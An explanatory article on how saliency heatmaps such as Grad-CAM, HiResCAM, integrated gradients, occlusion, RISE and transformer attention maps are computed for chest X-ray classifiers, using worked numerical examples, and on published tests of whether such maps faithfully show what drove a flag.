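This example uses an invented network with only two feature maps, each a 2×2 grid. Map 1 responds to small round shadows and has a weight of 0.5. Map 2 responds to the ends of the first ribs and has a weight of −0.2. Real feature maps seldom have such tidy meanings. Written row by row, map 1 is [[4, 0], [1, 0]] and map 2 is [[0, 5], [1, 0]]. The top-left cell covers the patient's right upper lung, because X-rays appear on screen as if the patient were facing the radiologist.

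| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap is [[2, 0], [0.3, 0]], with its hot spot over the suspected nodule. The network also responded strongly to a rib end on the other side of the chest, and this counted against a nodule. A radiologist would reason similarly, since a matching shadow on the opposite side suggests that both shadows are ribs. But the heatmap shows a zero in the rib end's cell at the top right, the same value as in the bottom-right cell, where neither map responded.

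Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because they probably belong to other objects in the picture, and keeping them made the maps worse at locating the right one. That makes sense for finding a dog in a photograph that also contains a cat, but for a radiologist checking a flag, the evidence against it is often the most useful part. In the same paper, they propose reversing the sign of the gradients and drawing a second map to show this evidence. In the example, the second map would show a 1 in the top right and zeros everywhere else.

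### What averaging the gradients can hide

Grad-CAM can also highlight a place that had no effect on the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces this problem to the averaging step. Suppose the gradients behind map 1's weight of 0.5 were 0 in the top left, 1 in the top right, 1 in the bottom left and 0 in the bottom right. The zero in the top left means that a small change to map 1 there would not change *z*. Grad-CAM still multiplies the 4 in that cell by the average gradient, 0.5, and produces its hot spot.

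HiResCAM, an alternative to Grad-CAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding the maps together. If map 2's gradient is −0.2 in every cell, the result after removing negatives is [[0, 0], [0.8, 0]]. The hot spot is now at the bottom of the image instead of in the right upper lung, where Grad-CAM placed it. The Grad-CAM version would have looked better to a radiologist because it sat on the suspected nodule, but it was unfaithful to the model's computation.

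Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM highlights only places that raised the score if the network's last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single final layer. They also prove that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give identical maps if the network averages each feature map before that final layer, because every cell of a map then has the same gradient. Standard ResNet and DenseNet networks, which are common in radiology research, do this averaging. Whether a Grad-CAM map has the averaging problem therefore depends on the network's architecture, which a radiologist cannot see from the overlay.

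### A nodule inside a five-centimetre cell

Many standard networks take an image 224 pixels wide and reduce it to a 7×7 grid by the last convolutional layer. On a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell is 5 cm across. A 9 mm nodule covers about 2.5% of a cell's area, so a hot cell could reflect the nodule, a rib, a blood vessel or a combination of them.

The coarse grid is much less of a problem for large findings. According to *High resolution weakly supervised localization architectures for medical images* (2020), an enlarged heart covers more than 17% of a chest X-ray on average, while a nodule covers much less than 1%. One cell of a 7×7 grid covers about 2%. The grid also makes the chest-drain shortcut hard to detect, because a drain can lie within a few centimetres of the lung edge. If both fall in the same cell, even a perfectly faithful map cannot show which one the network used.

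Enlarging the grid hides how coarse it is. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, gives each pixel a blend of the values in the nearest cells. For example, halfway between the centres of a cell with value 2 and a cell with value 0, the overlay shows a 1. The software turns 49 numbers into about 50,000 pixels this way, so the heatmap looks smooth and seems to have a precise peak. But the peak of an isolated hot cell lies at the cell's centre, wherever in the cell the nodule is. A nodule in the corner of a 5 cm cell would be about 3.5 cm from the peak.

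The coloured area shows neither the nodule's margin nor the exact pixels that the network used. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) explains that each cell's value depends on a region of the original image, and that the pixels near the middle of that region count most. Ordinary enlargement ignores this and only fills in values between neighbouring cells.

A larger input image produces a finer grid. With an image 1,024 pixels wide, the same kind of network produces a 32×32 grid with cells about 1.1 cm across, but it must process about 21 times as many pixels. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) tested Grad-CAM maps at several input sizes. The maps were much better at locating nodules, masses and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) at 1,024 pixels than at any smaller size. For an enlarged heart, they performed best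 at 256 pixels and second worst at 1,024. The test was lenient, since it required only 10% overlap between the predicted and marked areas.

Another approach is to sharpen the feature maps before computing the heatmap. *FeatUp* (2024) trains extra software to do this, expanding a 14×14 grid to 224×224. On everyday photographs, its heatmaps were better than ordinary ones at picking out the regions that affected the classification. These results don't show whether the added detail can be trusted for something as small as a 9 mm nodule.

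### Colour, cut-offs and smoothing

Before displaying a heatmap, software normally rescales it so that the highest value becomes 1. The example map [[2, 0], [0.3, 0]] becomes [[1, 0], [0.15, 0]]. The same map with values a hundred times smaller would produce the same picture. Red therefore marks the highest value in that image, which may represent very weak evidence.

A heatmap can show a radiologist a well-placed hot spot for a finding to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a photograph of a dog and a cat. They added imperceptible noise until the network classified the photograph as an airliner with more than 99.99% certainty. The network's probability for the dog's breed was almost zero, yet the Grad-CAM map for that breed still highlighted the dog. They count this as a strength because the method could still locate the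 animals.

Rescaling also puts a red spot on almost every flagged image, whether the flag is right or wrong, so only the spot's position or shape could help the reader. A fixed colour scale for all patients would show how strong the evidence is, but much of that information would duplicate the score.

The software may also hide values below a cut-off. In the worked example, the bottom-left cell has 15% of the maximum value. A cut-off of 10% would leave two coloured regions, while a cut-off of 20% would leave one, making it look as if the network had relied on the suspected nodule alone. The meaning of the colours also varies. In a single figure, Selvaraju and colleagues use red for strong evidence in their own maps and blue in the comparison maps. Rainbow scales make gradual changes look like edges, which a radiologist could mistake for the border of a lesion. Showing the cells as unsmoothed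 squares would look cruder but would show the resolution more accurately.

### Other ways to measure importance

Heatmaps from different methods can look alike even though they measure different things.

| Method | What a high value means | Runs of the network per image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Patterns that generally raise the score are strong here | 1, plus a gradient calculation |
| Integrated gradients | This pixel accounts for a large share of the score | 20 to 300 |
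| Occlusion | The score falls when something covers this place | One for each position of the cover |
| RISE | The score tends to be high when this place is visible | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Attention map | The model took much information from this patch | 1 |

Integrated gradients works on individual pixels. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed it to fix a weakness of plain gradients. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's value goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a pixel value of 2 the gradient is zero, so the pixel appears irrelevant even though it is responsible for the whole output. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, usually a black image, and brightening it in steps until it becomes the real one. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

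IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *t*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*t*

Here *x* is the real image, *x*′ is the baseline, *F* is the network's score and *t* runs from 0 (baseline) to 1 (real image). In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the change of 2 gives the pixel's full credit of 1. The values for all pixels add up to the difference between the real image's score and the baseline's. If the invented X-ray scores 0.82 and a black baseline scores 0.02, the pixel values add up to 0.80.

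The choice of baseline matters a great deal on X-rays. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black receives no credit, however much the network relied on it, because it does not differ from the baseline. A pneumothorax looks dark on an X-ray, so the method may give the least credit to the region that shows the disease.

Occlusion tests the network more directly. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. On the invented X-ray, the score might fall from 0.82 to 0.30 when the square covers the spot and barely change when it is anywhere else. In their photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on a wheel. A strong response inside the network is therefore weak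 evidence that the output depends on it.

A grey square on a lung is also unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may fall for that reason alone. Occlusion can miss important evidence too. If an X-ray shows two nodules and either is enough for a high score, covering one at a time barely changes the score, so neither appears important.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) reduces this second problem by hiding many places at once. It generates random 7×7 patterns with about half the cells dark, enlarges them smoothly to image size, and runs the network on each masked image. A pixel's importance is roughly the average score over the runs in which it was visible. Suppose four runs give scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.3, and the spot was visible only in the first two. Its importance is 0.75. A pixel on the shoulder that was visible in the first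 and third runs gets 0.5, which is the average of all four scores. An irrelevant pixel therefore scores near the overall average rather than zero, and the reader has to judge the spot against that background.

RISE needs only the image and the score, so outside researchers could apply it to a commercial product whose internal workings are secret, as long as the product accepts altered images. With few masks, the result depends heavily on chance. Petsiuk and colleagues themselves show RISE maps with obvious background noise, although *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for software that locates objects, describes the maps as smooth and free of noise.

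Attention maps come from transformers, the type of network behind most vision-language models. These models divide the image into patches and represent each patch and each piece of the text as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, the model updates each token by mixing in information from others, and its attention weights set the proportions. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied models that answer questions about chest X-rays. For one family of models, they took the weights linking the last text token to 256 image patches and averaged them over several layers to make a 16×16 map. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each patch would be about 2.2 cm across.

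An attention weight shows how much information the model took from a patch, but not whether that information raised or lowered the chance of a given answer. The model calculates the weights before it produces the answer, so the map would be the same for "nodule" and "no nodule". Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) add in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that raw attention shows only part of how information moves through the network. A variant, attention rollout, combines the weights from all layers, but they note that it has no firm theoretical basis. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that attention was a poor indicator of which patches changed a model's answer.

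The methods define importance differently, so some disagreement between them is normal. It becomes worrying if, for example, one map highlights a mass and another the edge of the film. In such cases, *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recommends checking the maker's validation data and raising the discrepancy with the vendor. It advises radiologists against choosing the map that fits their own impression, since this would only confirm what they already believed.

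### Why a detector's box is a different kind of evidence

A bounding box from a product such as qXR-Detect is produced differently from a heatmap, though the two may look similar. A detector learns from images on which people have marked the findings. For each candidate region, it outputs the position and size of a box, along with a score. The box is therefore a prediction of where an annotator would mark a finding. An outline is the same kind of prediction in finer detail, often pixel by pixel.

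Neither shows what the network used to make its prediction. The box, like a classifier's score, is an output that needs explaining. A detector could draw an accurate box around a real pneumothorax because it had recognised the chest drain outside the box. To check this, a researcher would have to cover the drain and see whether the box's score fell.

For the same reason, a heatmap that matches a human-drawn box is not necessarily faithful. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises cars partly from the road beneath them. A faithful heatmap would include the road, and so would score lower on a test based on boxes drawn around cars.

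The radiologist may not be able to tell from the display which kind of evidence it shows. Selvaraju and colleagues turned heatmaps into boxes by keeping only values above 15% of the maximum and drawing a rectangle around the largest remaining region. Such a box looks just like one from a trained detector. A product could also colour a detector's pixel-by-pixel predictions so that they resemble a Grad-CAM map. Or it could use one network to score the exam and another to draw the boxes, in which case the boxes would give no information about how the first network reached its score.

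A detector can place a box closely around a 9 mm spot, and a tester can check the box's position against expert markings. A good box is usually better than a highlighted area several centimetres wide for directing a radiologist to a suspected nodule. A faithful heatmap is more useful for discovering that the network relied on something outside the lesion.

### What even a faithful heatmap leaves out

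Heatmaps work best when relevant and irrelevant evidence are in different parts of the image. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in image-search photographs, and it misclassified several female doctors and male nurses. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that it was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the training images by gender, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82% to 90%. However, the researchers could look for a pattern across many heatmaps, and a radiologist checking a flag usually has only one.

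Location helps little when the relevant and irrelevant evidence lie in the same place. A red patch on the invented nodule could mean that the network responded to its size, density or margin. Even a map fine enough to pick out the margin alone would not show whether the score rose because the margin was irregular or because it was smooth. Irregular margins are usually more suggestive of cancer than smooth ones, but a network that had learned the reverse could produce the same map as one that had learned the correct rule.

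Methods that keep negative values solve only part of this. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions received positive values and their interiors negative ones, which suggests that the network relied on the boundaries. The map does not show which properties of the boundaries mattered, such as their sharpness, shape or contrast.

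Features can also matter in combination. For example, a network's output might be the smaller of two numbers, one for how irregular a nodule's margin is and one for how dense the nodule is. If the margin scores 1 and the density scores 3, the output is 1. Integrated gradients, starting from zero for both, gives the margin all the credit. Another well-founded method, borrowed from game theory, gives each feature half. Neither answer shows that the network needed both features. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same numbers in an abstract example, concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They also acknowledge more generally that integrated gradients does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network.

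The choice between malignant and benign is especially hard to show on a heatmap. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the evidence for each animal is in a different place, so Grad-CAM can draw two different maps. The evidence for a nodule being malignant or benign lies within the same 9 mm, so the two maps could highlight the same spot, and the radiologist would still not know why one score was higher.

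A wrong flag can therefore come with a convincing map. Selvaraju and colleagues used a sharper version of Grad-CAM to examine photographs that their network had misclassified, and found that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". An engineer can learn from such a map which objects the network confuses, but a radiologist cannot tell from it that the flag is wrong.

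## Tests of whether heatmaps show what drove the flag

Researchers test heatmaps indirectly because there is no record of the true reason for a flag to compare them with. They compare heatmaps with radiologists' marks, scramble the network's weights, make small changes to the image, or hide parts of it and record how the score changes. These tests detect different faults, so a heatmap can pass one and fail another.

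### Overlap with radiologists' marks

In the most common test, a radiologist outlines the finding and a program measures how well the heatmap matches the outline. One measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If the outline covers 100 pixels, the heatmap's hot region covers 300, and 60 pixels lie in both, the IoU is 60 / 340, or about 0.18. The "pointing game" is more lenient because it counts a hit whenever the heatmap's hottest point lies inside the outline, however far the rest of the colour spreads.

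Saporta, Rajpurkar and colleagues published the best-known benchmark of this kind in 2022. According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, they ran seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, on chest X-rays with ten types of finding. Two experienced radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but the heatmaps' average overlap with the reference outlines was 24% worse than the benchmark radiologists'. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

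Perfect overlap is an unrealistic target because people disagree about where a finding ends. In *CheXthought* (2026), a large collection of clinicians' reasoning and marks on chest X-rays, two annotators' marks had an average IoU of 0.60. Fully trained doctors agreed with each other slightly less than second-year trainees did.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, reused the 2022 outlines. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 findings from the benchmark, the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. Radiologists asked to mark one representative point hit the outline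 88.8% of the time. Results varied widely between findings. The convolutional network's heatmap hit the heart in 96.4% of NIH patients with an enlarged heart, but hit pleural thickening in 5.3% of cases in Hanoi.

Poor overlap between a heatmap and the lesion has at least two possible causes, and the overlap figure alone can't distinguish between them. *Clinical domain knowledge-derived template improves post hoc AI explanations in pneumothorax classification* cites an earlier benchmark in which a network had an AUC of 0.993 for pneumothorax, but its heatmaps covered only 7.0% of the area radiologists had outlined. The network may have relied on something outside the lesion, such as a chest drain, or it may have used the lesion while the heatmap method failed to show it.

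Good overlap is also hard to interpret, because some findings are nearly always in the same place. A heatmap that highlights the middle of the chest in every patient can still overlap an enlarged heart. In 2026, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad (IIIT Hyderabad) tested for this in an audit of four vision-language models. They compared the heatmaps with radiologists' marks and with simple anatomical templates, which were made by averaging locations over many patients and used nothing from the X-ray under examination.

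On typical cases, the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than the templates, according to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian press report on the audit. Two of the models, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma, showed localisation tied to the individual image, but only on atypical cases, where the finding looked clearly different from the average. A heatmap that is no more accurate than a template gives a radiologist no more information than an anatomy textbook would. Benchmarks made up mostly of typical cases will therefore tend to overrate heatmaps.

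In the same audit, the heatmaps became less accurate when the researchers removed the diagnostic information from the models' input. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, told The New Indian Express that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. If he is right, a model that wrongly diagnoses a pneumothorax will highlight where a pneumothorax usually is, and the heatmap will look much like one for a correct diagnosis.

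The Hyderabad team also asked two radiologists to judge heatmaps on 124 cases. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped more with radiologists' marks, but the two rated MedGemma's higher. The researchers suggest that a radiologist may want to see the area around an abnormality to judge its extent, so a broader heatmap can be more useful than a tight one. With only two raters, the preference could also reflect personal taste.

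Having a radiologist grade heatmaps directly tests how plausible the heatmaps are. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), one radiologist graded 116 heatmaps on a scale from 5 (a hot spot centred on the disease) to 1 (heat on unrelated anatomy or hardware). A heatmap that correctly showed a network's reliance on a chest drain would get the lowest grade. A developer who chose a heatmap method by such grades could therefore discard the one that best exposed the network's mistakes.

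Overlap tests also cannot measure how often false flags come with convincing heatmaps, because a false flag has no real finding for a radiologist to outline.

### Randomising the network's weights

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced a different kind of test in *Sanity checks for saliency maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the heatmaps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about disease, so a heatmap that barely changes cannot reflect what the trained network learned. According to a summary by Poolpol and colleagues, some heatmap methods were insensitive to the network's weights or to its training labels.

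A heatmap method can fail to show what drove the flag if it mostly traces edges in the image. On a chest X-ray, those edges belong to the ribs, lung borders and heart, so the heatmap looks anatomical even if the network doesn't work. A radiologist couldn't tell from a single heatmap whether it does.

Chapagai and colleagues ran the test on their two networks. After they randomised the final layer, the correlation between the new Grad-CAM maps and the originals was 0.03 for the convolutional network and −0.13 for the transformer. The maps had changed almost completely, which counts as a pass. This is not very surprising for the convolutional network, because Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a weight that comes directly from the final layer. Randomising that layer will scramble the heatmap almost regardless of how good the explanation was.

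The test is most useful for ruling methods out, and a heatmap that fails it should not be shown to radiologists. Passing shows only that the heatmap depends in some way on the trained network. The heatmap may still be badly placed, as these maps were for more than 40% of the benchmark findings.

### Small changes to the image

If a heatmap shows why the network gave its output, the heatmap and the output should change together. Suppose someone adds noise to the invented chest X-ray, too faint for a person to see, and the score drops from 0.82 to 0.30. If the heatmap stays exactly the same, it does not show what caused the drop. The two also fail to change together if the noise moves the hot spot to the other lung but leaves the score at 0.82.

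In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested for both faults with a measure they named prediction-saliency correlation, which compares the change in the network's output with the change in its heatmap. A value of 1 means the two changes rise and fall together, and 0 means they are unrelated. The team tested seven common methods on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images. On the chest X-rays, the highest values were 0.25 for sensitivity (whether the heatmap changes when the output does) and 0.12 for robustness (whether the heatmap stays the same when the output does).

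The researchers also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without knowing how it worked. They could alter the images so that its AUC fell by 8.6% while the heatmaps stayed the same. Two radiologists who tried to identify the altered images in 270 pairs of X-rays were right less than 44.8% of the time, so neither the X-ray nor the heatmap would have alerted a reader to the change.

These results describe a worst case, because the researchers looked for alterations that would stop the heatmap from matching the output, and ordinary scanner noise is not designed to do that. Some of the heatmaps' insensitivity may also come from rescaling, which hides changes in the strength of the evidence. Even so, a radiologist cannot treat an unchanged heatmap as a sign that the system is still working properly.

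### Hiding parts of the image

Hiding a region and running the network again is the most direct test of whether that region mattered. Sadanandan and Behzadan used it to check the attention maps of vision-language models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They divided each image into a grid of 256 patches, covered one patch at a time with grey, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer fell. This gave them a map of each patch's measured importance to compare with the attention map.

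To compare the two maps, they ranked the patches by attention and by measured importance, then calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, −1 means it is reversed, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. The table gives their results on the PadChest dataset, along with the share of each map that fell inside the radiologist's box. MedGemma appears three times because they tested the original and two versions with additional training.

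| Model | Correlation | Attention inside the box | Measured importance inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.10 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, some layers retrained | −0.05 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, all layers retrained | −0.17 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | −0.12 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.14 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

The attention maps did not show which patches mattered. MedGemma's map made the model look worse than it was, because the area inside the radiologist's box affected its answers more than the map suggested. Qwen3-VL's map had the opposite error. Almost a fifth of its attention lay inside the box, but hiding patches there made little difference to its answers. LLaVA-RAD had the only positive correlation, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was almost nothing for a heatmap to explain. Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout found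 something similar in *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, where their own implementation of LLaVA-RAD performed as well with a single average of its 1,369 image patches as with all of them.

Sadanandan and Behzadan emphasise that most of the correlations are negative, but the correlations are also small. On a second dataset, the MedGemma correlations were slightly positive, between 0.05 and 0.06. It is safer to conclude that attention and importance were almost unrelated than that the models reliably attended to the wrong places. Integrated gradients did no better on PadChest. Its correlation with measured importance was between −0.21 and −0.28 when the researchers counted any change in the answer, in either direction.

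They also measured overlap, with better controls than most earlier work. For the original MedGemma, attention covered 3.7% of the radiologist's true box, 4.2% of a box shifted to one side, and 5.2% of a box placed at random far away. Without these controls, a reader could take any overlap with the true box as a sign of success.

### How strong is the contrast with ordinary classifiers?

Sadanandan and Behzadan included two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers with Grad-CAM maps to show that the tests could detect a good heatmap. They report that both passed and conclude that the failure is specific to the vision-language models' heatmaps. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Only 20.9% of one classifier's heat fell inside the radiologists' outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best vision-language heatmap. That classifier's peak fell inside the outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 42.9%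 for the attention map of the fully retrained MedGemma.

The classifiers passed because their heatmaps matched the outlines better than shuffled heatmaps did, by a statistically significant margin. Some MedGemma heatmaps also beat shuffled ones. But about four-fifths of the classifier's heat lay outside the disease, which matters more to a radiologist than statistical significance.

The evidence that the classifiers' heatmaps were faithful is even weaker. The researchers give no patch-by-patch correlations for them. Instead, they report an insertion test, which starts with a blank image and restores patches from hottest to coldest. If the heatmap is faithful, the network's confidence should rise quickly. The average confidence during this process was 0.690 for one classifier's heatmaps and 0.666 when patches were restored in random order. This difference of 0.024 equals the largest that any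 vision-language model showed in either direction. The study gives good reason to distrust the vision-language models' attention maps, but it is only weak evidence that Grad-CAM is faithful on an ordinary classifier.

In a simpler experiment from the same paper, without heatmaps, the researchers hid the area inside the radiologist's box, then a random area of the same size, and compared the effects on CheXagent, a vision-language model specialised in chest X-rays. Hiding the boxed area had a much larger effect on one dataset, but on PadChest the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The model apparently relied on the marked disease in one dataset and not in the other, so a hospital cannot assume that a reassuring result from elsewhere applies to its own patients.

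### How hiding tests can mislead

Hiding a patch can lower the score simply because the altered image is unlike those the network was trained on. Poolpol and colleagues measured the size of this problem on breast MRI scans. They trained a transformer to classify scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and tested seven heatmap methods on 116 scans. In their main test, they hid patches from hottest to coldest and recorded the model's confidence at each step. If a heatmap is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, so lower average confidence is better.

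They hid patches in four ways. Three replaced the patch with black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, left the patch out of the transformer's calculations. The table shows the results for three heatmap methods and for hiding patches in random order.

| Order of hiding | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Left out of calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
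| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, none of the heatmaps appeared much better than chance. Grad-CAM was barely better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. The black was far darker than anything in the scans, and the model lost confidence almost as fast wherever the patches were. When the researchers left patches out of the calculation instead, confidence fell much more slowly for a random order, and the difference between random and Grad-CAM grew from 0.008 to 0.176.

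The order of the methods also changed with patch color. Gradient attention rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, was marginally ahead with black patches, while Grad-CAM was ahead with white ones. HiResCAM did clearly worse than Grad-CAM whenever the test could separate them. HiResCAM's mathematical guarantee does not cover transformers like the one tested.

The team also found that comparing Grad-CAM with raw attention was unfair, because Grad-CAM explains one particular answer, such as "malignant", while raw attention is the same for every answer. When they averaged Grad-CAM over all three answers, its result rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for attention from the model's last layer. Part of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from being computed for a specific answer. The same problem weakens Sadanandan and Behzadan's comparison of raw attention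 with each patch's effect on a specific answer, although answer-specific methods also failed their test.

The ranking of methods may not carry over to other systems, because it comes from one breast MRI model that was right only 57% of the time. The problem with fillers probably does carry over, particularly to convolutional networks, which have no attention mechanism to mask and so always need something in place of the hidden patch. Testers can try several fillers and check that the conclusion holds. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this and found no filler that produced a positive correlation.

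Another safeguard is to test heatmaps on images where the region that drove the model's answer is already known. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept a test case only if editing the marked region changed the model's answer and editing the background did not. A heatmap that misses the marked region in such a case fails to show what the model relied on. However, this selection excludes images where the model relied on the background, including those with the shortcuts a radiologist would most like to discover.

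### Do wrong flags come with different heatmaps?

None of these tests measures whether a heatmap helps separate correct flags from wrong ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and hospital, which gave the researchers many errors to study.

They measured plausibility using a measure they named anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the heat within the chest region divided by the share of the image that region occupies. If the chest takes up half of the image and contains 80% of the heat, the enrichment is 1.6. Heat spread evenly over the whole image gives a value of 1.

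For the convolutional network, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for both correct and incorrect flags. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct flag had a higher enrichment than a randomly chosen incorrect one; chance would give 50%. They did the same for how far the score was above its threshold.

| Test site | Right flag has more heat in the chest | Right flag has a score further above the threshold |
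|---|---|---|
| NIH (where the network was trained) | 48% | 65% |
| Stanford | 49% | 61% |
| Hanoi | 62% | 69% |

The heatmap was useless for separating right flags from wrong ones at the two American sites and somewhat informative in Hanoi, but the score did better at every site. In Hanoi, keeping the half of the flags with the most heat in the chest reduced the share of wrong flags from 56.6% to 50.3%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Keeping the half with the highest scores reduced it to 42.1%, a ratio of about 1.8. At the NIH, selecting flags by heatmap in the same way slightly raised the share of wrong flags.

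The heatmap also added almost no information about errors beyond what the score provided. The researchers built an error detector from the score and a measure of how stable it was when they mirrored the image. Adding enrichment never improved the detector's AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the NIH, among flags with similar scores, those with more heat in the chest had been slightly more likely to be wrong, and the detector applied this pattern in Hanoi, where the opposite was true. Much of the reversal probably came from differences in which findings the network flagged at each hospital. Within a single type of finding, enrichment was close to chance at predicting errors at both hospitals.

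One reason for the poor result is that the same misleading shadow, such as a rib end, can produce both the wrong flag and the hot spot. In networks that average each feature map before a single final layer, the heatmap and the score are linked exactly, because adding up the Grad-CAM values before removing the negative ones gives the network's raw output *z*, apart from a constant. In the earlier example with two feature maps, the four values 2, −1, 0.3 and 0 add up to 1.3. The map spreads the score over the image, so it can add information about location but is not independent evidence that the flag is correct.

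Enrichment is a crude measure, however, because it only distinguishes heat inside the chest from heat outside it, and both a nodule and a rib end are inside. A radiologist looks at a heatmap in much more detail and might notice errors that enrichment misses. The NIH labels also came from written reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong there were probably right. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge both points, and they did not test heatmaps on readers. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) audited heatmaps on false positives using X-rays from the same Hanoi collection. They likewise warn that a plausible heatmap can accompany an incorrect prediction.

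### When a heatmap exposes a shortcut and when it hides one

Developers often justify heatmaps because they can expose shortcuts, such as relying on a chest drain to detect pneumothorax. The European Society of Radiology's *AI Blog* describes chest drains as a confounder that limits the accuracy of pneumothorax detection. A heatmap can reveal that a network relies on the drain if the method is faithful, the drain is far enough from the lung edge for the heatmap's coarse grid to separate them, and the viewer knows that a drain is not evidence of a pneumothorax.

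These conditions often fail, and some shortcuts have no specific location. Very sick patients often have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, which changes the contrast and geometry of the whole image. A network that has learned to associate those changes with disease is using information from all over the image, but a rescaled heatmap will still show a red spot somewhere. If the spot is on the lung, the heatmap makes the shortcut harder to notice.

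Attempts to improve heatmaps can also hide shortcuts. *Clinical domain knowledge-derived template*, the paper that reported the 7.0% overlap, proposes using a radiologist's outline of a lesion to build a template of where a pneumothorax is likely to be, then correcting the heatmap with it. If the software deleted all heat outside such a template, the overlap with radiologists' marks would improve, but the heat over a drain in the middle of the lung would disappear. The radiologist could then no longer see from the heatmap that the network relies on the drain.

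A flag may be right even when its heatmap exposes a shortcut, because networks learn shortcuts that usually give the right answer. In a hypothetical hospital, a network flags 100 patients for pneumothorax, and 70 of the flags are right because most patients with a chest drain still have some air around the lung. The heatmap highlights the drain in 50 of the 70 right flags and in 15 of the 30 wrong ones. Flags with the drain highlighted are therefore right 77% of the time (50 of 65), and the others 57% of the time (20 of 35). A radiologist who rejected every flag with the drain highlighted would reject the more accurate group.

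She should instead conclude that the flag contains little information beyond the presence of the drain, which she can already see. She then has to examine the lung edge as if the software had flagged nothing. The heatmap has helped her understand the network's flag but has given her no information about the patient.

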